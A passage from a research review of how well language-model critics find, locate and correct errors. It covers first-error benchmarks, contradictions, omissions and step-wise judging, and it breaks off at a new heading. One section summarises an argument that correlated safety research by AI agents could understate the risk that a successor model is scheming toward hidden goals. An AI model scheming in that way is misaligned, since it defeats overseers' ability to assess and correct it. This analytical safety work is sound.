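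In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers and found that repeated verdicts were not independent. A single verdict wrongly rejected about 33% of correct answers. Rejecting an answer if any of nine verdicts was negative raised that to 69%, whereas nine independent verdicts would have wrongly rejected about 97%. These were repeated judgements of the same answer, though, and mistakes about different steps may coincide less often.

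Tyen and colleagues found that critics raised considerably more false alarms on puzzle solutions without mistakes when asked to judge each step rather than the whole solution. GPT-4's overall score still rose from 39.8% to 52.9%, because most of the solutions in the test contained a mistake. The same change could have lowered the score on a set of mostly correct solutions.

### Finding the first wrong step

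Most tests of localisation require a critic to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ignores later steps because it can be debatable whether they are wrong. If a solver calculates x = 2 when it should be 3, for example, the next steps may apply valid rules to the wrong value. The first error does not have this ambiguity, at least in principle.

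Newer models are much better at locating errors than those Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the same test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how often GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3 (2025) correctly named the first wrong step or said there was none.

| Puzzle | Average steps | GPT-4 | o3 |
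|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 24.5 | 17.1% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did worse on the puzzles with longer solutions. o3 didn't follow this pattern on the longest ones, the bracket puzzles, where it scored 88.7%. Bracket solutions follow a nearly fixed format, so a capable critic may be able to check 25 of their steps more reliably than a dozen steps of sorting words. Ambiguous labels can't explain o3's difficulty with sorting words, because the people who labeled those solutions agreed almost perfectly. The puzzles differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length, but o3's results show that a critic can do well on a long solution when its steps are simple enough.

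People agree less about mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first error. Even with reference solutions, the first three experts all agreed on where the first error was in only 66.7% of the flawed solutions to the easiest problems and 47.8% of those to the hardest. It was evidently easier to agree that a solution was sound, which all three did for 95.9% of the sound solutions to the easiest problems and 80.1% of those to the hardest.

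Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three of five experts agreed, about 30% of the total. This made the labels more trustworthy but probably also removed many errors that have no obvious location. A critic's score on the remaining solutions may therefore overstate how well the critic would locate errors in ordinary work. The test also can't separate the effect of solution length from that of problem difficulty, because flawed solutions averaged 8.6 steps for the hardest problems and 5.3 for the easiest.

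The best critics in that study were models from 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on harder material. It used 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts marked all 1,860 steps, and critics had three tasks: judge each step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. Each score below is the mean of a critic's accuracy on sound items and its accuracy on flawed items, so a critic that approves everything gets about 50%.

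| Critic | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini did best at judging whole solutions and worst at finding the first error. The marking scheme makes this gap likely because it counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. An early error can then produce a long run of wrong steps. A critic that detects any one of them can reject the solution, but to find the first error it must identify the exact step where the mistake began.

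Weaker critics such as Llama have the opposite problem to false alarms. They approve nearly every step, including wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini wrote that two expressions were equal everywhere but proved it only at a single point. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment. The error was in one place, and there was a definite question to check, but the critic didn't check whether the proof covered every point.

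Asking critics to judge every step, then taking the first one they marked wrong, raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 70.6% to 76.7% and Gemini's from 52.5% to 66.1%. But some weaker critics became worse at balancing missed errors against false alarms. More reasoning before the verdict also helped. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over several quick checks did not help. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a critic has to work through the steps in order, which would mean that the steps of a proof are less separate than their numbering implies.

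Localisation is also the harder task when critics check agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest critic, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

Such scores need a baseline, because first errors aren't spread evenly. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which records models attempting scientific tasks, 68.1% of the flawed attempts went wrong at the first step. A critic that always named that step would score 68.1% without reading anything. The test's setup may have caused some of this, since the first step was usually a tool call. But errors also cluster near the beginning of the mathematics solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected.

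### Where an error starts and where it becomes visible

Suppose a club has 30 members, with four adults for every child. A solver mistakenly writes "three adults for every child" and then correctly divides 30 by 4 to get 7.5 children. A critic may detect a flaw, because there can't be half a child, but blame the division instead of the ratio in the line above.

This error has a single site, but a critic that doesn't reread the question can recognise it only from what follows. For that critic, it is close to a dispersed error by this report's definitions, although a benchmark would give it one step number like any other error. Tests in which critics look for the first wrong step therefore fix the number of sites but don't control the evidence span. They also have no matching set of dispersed errors, so they can't show that local errors are easier to catch.

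*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method meant to separate the origin of an error from the point where it becomes visible. An ordinary step-by-step critic checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps already accepted. PRO also checks whether each step is a sound basis for the next. If the two checks conflict, it breaks that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then shortlists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and chooses the most likely.

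Their most useful experiment for judging the effect of length uses an arithmetic task whose depth they can set. They planted errors in half of the solutions and had Llama 3.3 70B look for the first one, using either PRO or an existing method that checks the steps in order:

| Depth of the task | Checking in order | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
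| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

The critic and the kind of arithmetic stay the same, so this comes closer to isolating length than any comparison between benchmarks. But greater depth both adds steps and lets an error propagate further before it becomes visible. Wang and colleagues attribute PRO's growing lead to this further propagation. The decline in localisation doesn't need that explanation, since accumulating false alarms would also make localisation worse in longer solutions. PRO recovered only about 10 of the 53 percentage points that the simpler method lost between the shallowest and deepest tasks.

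On medical reasoning, PRO found the planted first error 8 to 15 percentage points more often than checking in order, depending on the model. But for three of the four models, it also wrongly flagged 8 to 11 points more of the sound solutions. On primary-school mathematics, the gain was at most 6 points, and one model had none. All the models tested are well behind the current best, so the results are better evidence about the two methods than about what critics can do now.

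### Dividing the reasoning into steps

A critic can name a step more easily if the solution has clear steps. Samanta and colleagues had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, solve problems both by writing a continuous solution and by writing one complete step at a time and marking where each ended. When the answer was wrong, the model then had to find its own first error, go back to just before it and try again.

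Samanta and colleagues call the remaining text "clean" if it contains no error. Models chose a restarting point that left clean text 60% to 80% of the time with separate steps, and 30% to 45% with continuous text. With continuous text, they tended to pick a passage after the first error, which left that error in place.

The two formats differ in more than their step boundaries. With separate steps, the model identified the faulty step by number, but with continuous text it had to quote the faulty passage exactly, and a small misquotation could make it impossible to locate. Only about a third of the continuous cases had usable positions from both the model and the reference. Writing one step at a time also raised initial accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, so the two sets of solutions contained different errors.

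Three stronger models judged where each solution first went wrong, and when they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest error any of them had named as the reference. All three chose the same step only 51% of the time. A restarting point also counts as clean even if it is far too early, so a model that always went back to the beginning would score 100%. The larger models' choices, however, clustered around the reference step. The experiment therefore supports giving critics numbered steps to refer to, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an error being confined to one place.

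Restarting from a clean point was two to four times as likely to produce a correct answer as restarting after the error. The average difference was only about 5 percentage points, because most attempts failed either way. A successful correction doesn't prove that the model identified its mistake. In one published example, the answer required two integers, but the model got 59/11 for one of them. A continuous solution to the same problem shows the arithmetic slip, calculating 4 × (−8) − 23 as −59 instead of −55. The model attributed the error to its method, which was sound, then switched to another and got the right answer.

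### The error-depth hypothesis

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that the kind of error matters more than its location. According to this "error depth hypothesis", stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Shallow errors are slips in calculation, which a model can fix by checking again, while deep errors are misreadings of the question or flaws in the logic, which require rethinking the whole approach.

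Li had three models solve 500 primary-school mathematics problems, chosen for their complexity, and then asked each one to judge and correct its own wrong solutions:

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

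DeepSeek made the fewest errors and corrected the smallest share of them, as the hypothesis predicts. But it made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The hypothesis also fits Claude badly. Only 37% of Claude's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 62% of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors.

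The error type labels are weak evidence because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's shares were 44%, 33% and 22%, which fit a total of nine errors but not 30, so they may rest on very few cases. Li also reports no false alarm rates, so GPT-3.5 may have detected 81.5% of its errors by calling most solutions wrong.

Li separates detection, localisation and correction but reports no accuracy for localisation. The only evidence of its effect comes from hints about where a model's error was. Li concludes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with them, according to the paper's own figures. The hints came from the models' own attempts to find the error, so they may often have pointed to the wrong step. True locations raised the correction rate in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues, and they gave every model a modest gain in *MMErroR* (2026), which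 uses questions about images. Telling those models what type of error to look for helped more.

Each of Li's models examined only its own errors, so the critic changed along with the errors. A better test would give the same critic every wrong solution, with the errors classified by people, and mix in sound solutions to measure false alarms. It would also need to record each error's location separately from its depth. Misreading "four adults for every child" as three is a deep error in Li's sense, but it occupies one line, and a critic could catch it by comparing that line with the question.

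## What happens when a flaw is spread over many parts, or is something missing?

Some flaws don't show in any single line or passage, however carefully a critic reads it. The report on the sports hall could contain four kinds:

- **Contradiction:** two distant passages disagree, like the two figures for the roof area.
- **Accumulated bias:** many small errors point in the same direction, for example because every cost estimate is slightly too low.
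- **Omission:** something is missing, like the cost of the grid connection.
- **Unsound combination:** each part is sound, but together they don't support the conclusion.

### Passages that disagree

A report with 50 passages has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of passages that might contradict each other. Some contradictions appear only when a reader compares three passages, and 50 passages make 19,600 sets of three. Suppose one passage says that building starts in March 2027, another that it takes eight months, and a third that the hall opens in September 2027. Any two can be true together, but all three can't.

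More comparisons also mean more false alarms. A critic that wrongly objects to one in 1,000 sound passages would flag a sound report of 50 passages about 5% of the time. If it wrongly objected to one in 1,000 consistent pairs, it would flag the same report about 71% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

A critic can avoid most of these comparisons by searching for passages on the same subject. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches Wikipedia for passages related to a given fact and checks whether they conflict with it. The system helped people find substantially more contradictions, and its results suggest that about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in the encyclopedia. But a search works only if the critic picks the right fact to look up.

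Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice contradictions in stories. They had a model choose a fact from the first act of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, and people confirmed that the result contradicted itself. About half of the stories were unaltered originals, so guessing would be right about half the time.

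| Reader | Short stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| OpenAI o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 45% |
| Nine English students | 76% | Not tested |

Every model did worse on the longer stories. The longer ones were all fairy tales, while the short ones also included myths and historical fiction, so length wasn't the only difference. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On the longer stories, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 53% at its lowest effort setting to 45% at its highest. Sclar and colleagues often saw reasoning models settle on a wrong suspicion and stay with it.

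They also tried comparing every pair of sentences, using a small model trained to recognise contradictions. It judged 53% of the short stories correctly and almost never located the plot hole. Many sentences conflict only out of context. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and later chases a prince, which is consistent because his brothers wake him in between. A critic that sees only the sleep and the chase may report a contradiction. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still need the sentences in between.

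The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which used plot holes to train models to reason, still quoted o3-mini's 63% to show how hard the task was.

### One sentence or the whole book

In the plot-hole stories, the number of error sites and the distance between them can vary. An older experiment comes closer to isolating the evidence span. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of recent novels write pairs of claims about them. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim, which differed only in what they said about the same event or character. Models received the whole book with one claim at a time, and earned credit for a pair only if they judged both claims correctly. Guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs.

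For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book a person would need to settle the matter. The accuracy figures combine the results of six models:

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

The error is always in one short claim, so the decline fits the idea that errors are harder to catch when the evidence spans more text. But only about 15 pairs needed just a sentence or two of evidence, and claims about a whole book may be harder in other ways. People had little trouble with the task. Second readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels.

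Irrelevant text can hurt a critic even when the evidence stays the same. Karpinska and colleagues asked models about stories from four collections, giving them either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the entire collection, although the accuracy of Google's Gemini models changed little. Searching the book first helped mainly with narrow questions. When GPT-4o saw only the 50 excerpts that best matched a claim's keywords, it correctly judged 73.3% of the sentence-level claim pairs, but 41.4% of those that needed the whole book.

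These were the leading models of mid-2024, and the best, GPT-4o, judged 55.8% of all the pairs correctly. Later evidence from business documents is more mixed.

### Contradictions in financial documents

He and colleagues planted 4,123 errors of 15 types in 973 Chinese financial documents. A critic had to quote the faulty text and name the type of error. The table gives the share of errors that two models found for five of the types:

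| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible date, such as 31 April | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Dates that contradict each other | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Figures that differ between sections | 60.0% | 23.2% |
| Clauses that conflict | 43.4% | 16.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 22.2% | 12.6% |

Both models found impossible dates, which are local errors, more often than any of the contradictions. They were worst at finding wrong calculations, which He and colleagues planted within single paragraphs. Those errors are just as local as impossible dates, but a critic has to do the arithmetic to catch them, and these models had no calculator.

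When GPT-4o looked for contradictions, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. He and colleagues group contradictions and wrong calculations together as reasoning errors. GPT-4o found 57% of these and 52% of errors that require financial knowledge. But only 28% of its reports of reasoning errors were correct, and when it reported that figures differed between sections, it was right less than 10% of the time. A document full of numbers contains many pairs that look inconsistent, such as figures for the same item in different years.

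Two finance students checked 100 of the documents. They found 44% of the reasoning errors and 45% of the errors that require financial knowledge, so contradictions weren't especially hard for them. Unlike GPT-4o, they were correct about 85% of the time when they reported either kind of error.

An error's position in the document mattered too. Qwen3-14B had an F1 score of 22.7% on errors near the beginning, 13.1% on those in the middle and 20.6% on those near the end. Most, but not all, of the other models also scored lowest on errors in the middle. Scores were lowest on the longest types of document. The best model reached about 60% on industry research reports and under 10% on bond prospectuses, though the types of document differ in more than length.

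GPT-5 took only a small English version of the test. It found half of the 198 errors, and 57% of its reports were correct, but the results don't separate contradictions from other errors.

### Scattered evidence in code inspection

People also struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026). Software engineers studied a similar problem around 2000. Object-oriented programs divide their work among many small units called classes, so a reader may have to consult several files to understand one line. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood called a defect "delocalised" if the information needed to recognise it is spread throughout the software.

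In one study, 47 computer science students inspected code containing 20 defects. Six of the eight defects that the fewest students found were delocalised, meaning that the evidence for them was scattered, and nobody found two of those six. However, one delocalised defect was found by every student.

One of their examples is a short piece of code that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user. A reader has to know what three other pieces of code do to be sure that its central line is right, and none of the three is shown.

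Dunsmore and colleagues then developed a systematic reading method. The inspector starts with the classes that depend least on others and writes a brief description of what each piece of code does. When later code refers to that piece, the inspector can consult the description instead of rereading the code. In a trial with 64 students, those using this method took longer and found about as many defects on average as those who read however they liked. But at least one systematic reader found each defect, while everyone in the other group missed some of the same defects. Delocalised defects were again harder to find.

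In *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore and colleagues compared three ways of reading code: the systematic method, a checklist, and tracing a typical use of the program, such as a customer cancelling a flight booking. The checklist worked best overall, but each method had strengths, and they recommended combining them. To answer one of the checklist's questions, whether a class replaces any inherited behaviour that needs to be different, the reader has to look at the class the behaviour comes from. A good checklist can therefore direct readers to the distant comparisons most likely to matter, without requiring them to make every possible one.

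### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose the sports hall needs ten items that each really cost £100,000. Errors in such cost estimates are normally independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. This time every estimate is 8% too low. A critic looking at any one of them would see little cause for alarm, because an error of at least 8% in either direction occurs about one time in nine.

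The ten estimates together are £80,000 too low. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the expected error of the total would be only √10 × £5,000, or about £15,800. The actual error is about five times that, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. The effect grows with the number of parts, so with 100 estimates of the same kind, a bias of only 2.5% would put the total off by the same multiple of its expected error.

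A check on the total can therefore catch what checks on the parts miss, but the critic needs something accurate to compare the total with. If a similar hall's final cost predicts this one's only to within about 5%, the comparison adds £50,000 of uncertainty. The £80,000 shortfall is then only about 1.5 times the expected difference and no longer looks unusual.

A critic can also detect the bias from the parts if it records the direction of each error. Suppose it gets accurate quotes for all ten items and finds that every estimate is too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all ten would be too low only once in 1,024 times. A critic that only checks whether each estimate is within the normal range discards this information.

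The errors may also have a common cause that is easy to find. For example, if the report says that all its prices date from 2024, a critic can object to that one sentence. This arithmetic is about an invented report, so it explains why critics might miss an accumulated bias but doesn't measure how often they do.

### Something missing

To notice an omission, a critic has to know what should be there. Suppose a critic lists 60 things that a sports hall might need. The report includes 30 of them and leaves out one that this hall needs, the grid connection. The hall doesn't need the other 29. If the critic wrongly insists on one in ten of those 29, it raises about three false alarms along with the real omission. If the grid connection isn't on its list, it will miss the omission.

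LLM judges can miss omissions even when they have the source material to check against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. They had removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They paired each flawed note with a version without the flaw, and a good judge should give the flawed note a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones.

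Rewording the question and taking votes changed how many notes the judges flagged but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones, while a version that did everything in one call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the omissions, and neither worked when the note still mentioned the removed fact under another heading.

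Comparing a note with one written by a clinician wouldn't solve the problem, because a critic that relies on the reference note can't notice a fact missing from both. Fox and colleagues audited 98 such reference notes from two collections against their transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts.

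Omissions are also hard to spot in reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about a scene and changed one sentence in each. They removed a step that the conclusion needed, reversed a claim so that the explanation contradicted itself, or added an invented detail. They then asked 800 people and several models whether the reasoning contained an error:

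| Who checked, and how | False alarms | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, asked if there was an error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Model, asked if there was an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, given definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, told to look for missing steps | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

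Omissions were the hardest error for people and for all six models that Park and colleagues compared. Asking a model repeatedly barely helped. In five attempts at each item, it found only 42% of the omissions at least once. Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes, because a reader can reasonably treat a missing step as too obvious to mention.

Park and colleagues raised the detection rate for omissions from 31% to 79%, with no more false alarms, by defining the types of error, whereas Fox and colleagues achieved little with new wording. This is likely because Park and colleagues used short explanations and removed a step the conclusion depended on, so a critic could ask what the conclusion needed. By contrast, a medical consultation establishes dozens of facts, and a note can leave out any of them and still read well.

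Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as other planted errors, but Park and colleagues' participants missed most omissions. The difference may be because physicians know what a note should contain.

Models have trouble noticing omissions even when they can compare an edited document with the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying removed text but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate pieces of text to one another, has nothing to connect to where text is missing.

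In the financial documents, the models also caught visible gaps more often than invisible ones. GPT-4o found 74% of the errors in which a number was missing from a sentence, leaving a phrase like "an area of square metres". It found only 49% of cases where a document left out something readers would expect, such as how much a price had changed since the previous week. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 41% and 19%.

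A critic can still miss omissions when a checklist tells it what should be present. CONSORT is a standard checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. When researchers had models check 150 published trials against it, most models recognised items that the reports covered properly, with F1 scores above 0.85. On items that were missing, inadequate or not applicable, the scores rarely exceeded 0.40. High F1 scores are harder to achieve on rare categories, which may explain part of this gap. The best models in that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025.

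### Sound parts and an unsound conclusion

Leaving something out can make an account false even when every statement in it is true. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarised the story of the sleeping dragon, it omitted the brothers who wake him. Each remaining statement was true of the original story, but the summary contradicted itself.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a test of this problem. The test starts with accurate summaries of books and television episodes, which a model then rewrites so that each claim is still correct but the overall story is false. A critic that checks each claim against the source would find nothing wrong with such a text. Similarly, nearly half of the failed mathematical arguments examined in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* contained no faulty step.

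Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this kind of error could undermine plans to have AI agents research the safety of their successors. Each generation would produce evidence about whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. People or agents would then combine the evidence into an overall risk estimate. That estimate could be far too optimistic even if every piece of research were correct.

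Their example is a set of ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, which is a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. This assumes that the papers' results don't change the probability that the theory is true. A critic reviewing the papers one at a time could rightly approve all ten.

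Comparing the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that items can be related as a group even when no two of them are related. Suppose someone tosses two coins and writes "heads" on a card if they match and "tails" if they don't. Knowing the result of one coin doesn't help predict the other coin or the card, but any two of the three results determine the third.

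Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be more common in research by AI agents, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Agents can also produce far more papers, so there are more connections reviewers could miss. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make it easier to combine the evidence, but reviewers would then have to trust whoever chose those papers.

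Human researchers also share assumptions, and science has often recovered from the resulting mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not recover this way, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

They offer this as an argument and don't measure how often such errors occur, but they suggest experiments that could test parts of it. One would measure how well agents predict correlated events. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use other agents to help find them.

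## When does dividing the check into parts help?

A critic that can't judge a long report in one reading can check one cost, step or requirement at a time. Suppose an output has n parts, each with its own check. Two conditions matter:

- **No missed flaws:** if all n parts pass, the whole output is correct.
- **No false alarms:** if the whole output is correct, all n parts pass.

In a decomposable task, any flaw in the whole makes at least one part fail, and any failed part means the whole is flawed. The first condition makes dividing the check safe. Without it, a critic can check every part perfectly and still approve a flawed output. The second condition can fail when two wrong steps in a solution cancel out and the answer is still right.

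Dividing a check is safe only if the parts together cover everything that could go wrong. A critic that checked only the rows of a filled Sudoku grid would approve a grid with the digits 1 to 9 in order in every row, even though each column would repeat a single digit nine times. The parts can overlap, as rows and columns do.

### Wrong names and missing names

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on whether models can improve their own answers. It found no convincing case of a model doing so in general tasks with only a prompt to criticise itself. Several apparent successes came from unfair comparisons. One method used the correct answers to decide which responses not to revise, and another gave the model poor instructions for its first attempt and good ones for the revision.

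The exceptions were tasks with unusually easy checks, such as whether a sentence contains five required words or whether a sum comes to 24. Kamoi and colleagues also singled out tasks whose answers divide into parts, such as naming politicians born in New York.

Suppose a model is asked to name some politicians born in New York and answers with Theodore Roosevelt, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. A critic can check where each of them was born. Roosevelt and Trump were born in New York, but Bloomberg was born in Boston, so the critic removes his name. The request was only for "some" politicians, so the list is correct exactly when every name on it is.

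Suppose a model is asked for every US president born in New York City and names only Theodore Roosevelt. That name passes, but the answer is wrong because Trump is missing. Even an empty list would pass a check of each name, since it contains no wrong ones. To make this task decomposable, the critic has to go through all the presidents and check whether the answer correctly includes or omits each one. This works because a complete list of presidents exists. A critic couldn't check for missing politicians this way, because nobody has a complete list of them.

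Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, expresses the difference formally. Let C be the set of answers that a system proposes, and let P(x) mean that x really is an answer:

- **Correctness:** for every c in C, P(c) is true.
- **Completeness:** for every x, if P(x) is true, then x is in C.

Showing that every proposed solution is correct doesn't show that every correct solution was proposed, or vice versa. In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the unknown could be 0 or 2, but the system proposed only 2. A checker substituted 2 into the problem and approved the answer. It never tested 0 because the system hadn't proposed it. Solving the equation by computer and comparing the two sets of solutions revealed the missing solution.

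The survey by Kamoi and colleagues mainly covers work up to May 2024. Fable 5's results in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues show that a model can now catch errors even when the check isn't unusually easy, but that study didn't test whether models could correct their own errors.

### Judging an agent's work step by step

*Time to REFLECT* compares judging a research agent's work or report as a whole with judging it in pieces. Research agents search the web, read sources and write a report. The paper plants one flaw at a time in an agent's work or report and pairs each edited version with the original. Two people confirmed that the edited version had the intended failure and the original didn't. This produced 140 pairs with a reasoning failure, 132 with a tool-use failure and 200 with a flaw in the report.

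Fourteen judges scored each version separately, and a judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a higher score. When they scored whole outputs on several criteria, the best judge succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning failures, 54.5% of the tool failures and 47.5% of the flawed reports. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 90.9% of the pairs in which the agent chose the wrong tool, though there were only 11 of these, and on 37.0% of those in which a claim lacked support in the sources. Choosing the wrong tool is a local error, whereas finding an unsupported claim means comparing it with a source.

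Four of the judges also scored the agents' work one step at a time and the reports one passage at a time. In the table below, "work" refers to the pairs with reasoning failures. A rubric is a set of criteria that the judge scores separately. Without one, the judge gives a single overall score.

| Judge | Rubric | Work, whole | Work, by step | Report, whole | Report, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
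| Qwen3-8B | No | 3.6% | 25.7% | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.0% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.9% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 25.0% | 55.7% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

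Dividing the output helped in all 16 comparisons, usually by a lot, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because a tie counts as a miss. A judge that picked one version of each pair at random would succeed half the time, so Qwen3-32B's score of 0.0% probably comes from giving most pairs equal scores, and it doesn't mean that the model can't tell good work from bad. A single flawed step may not lower the score of a long piece of work from 8 to 7 out of 10, but it may well lower the score of that step.

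Suppose a judge gives both versions the same score on 80% of pairs when it scores whole outputs and on 30% when it scores steps, and is right on three out of four of the remaining pairs. If ties count as failures, its success rate rises from 15% to 52.5%, although it has become no better at telling which version is worse. If each tie instead earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, the rates would be 55% and 67.5%, and the gain would shrink from 37.5 percentage points to 12.5.

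Ties depend partly on how a judge reports its score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare attempts at command-line tasks. An ordinary judge, which reports only its most likely score, gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons. They instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. As they made the scale finer, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%, although the model had no new information.

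*Time to REFLECT* also doesn't explain how the step scores combine into a score for the whole. If the researchers compared only the edited step with the original one, they in effect told the judge where to look. A critic of real work would have to score every step, and false alarms about sound steps could distract it.

The paper is also inconsistent about which failures division helps with. According to its introduction, fine-grained judging helps most with large structural failures that a judge must trace across several stages. But according to its error analysis, holistic judging works better for failures that depend on wider context, such as a report drifting off topic or an agent reflecting on its results without changing its plan.

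The setup may explain part of this. A judge scoring a step was also given all the earlier steps. One of the structural failures is an agent repeating work, for example by searching again for a physics experiment it has already covered instead of moving on to another. A judge with access to the earlier searches can detect the repetition while scoring a single step. Omissions can also be easier to detect in one passage than in the whole report, because the edits that created them often replaced a detailed explanation with a vague summary. The differences between types of failure are based on two judges and about 30 to 40 pairs per type, so they may not be reliable.

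### Dividing by question instead of by place

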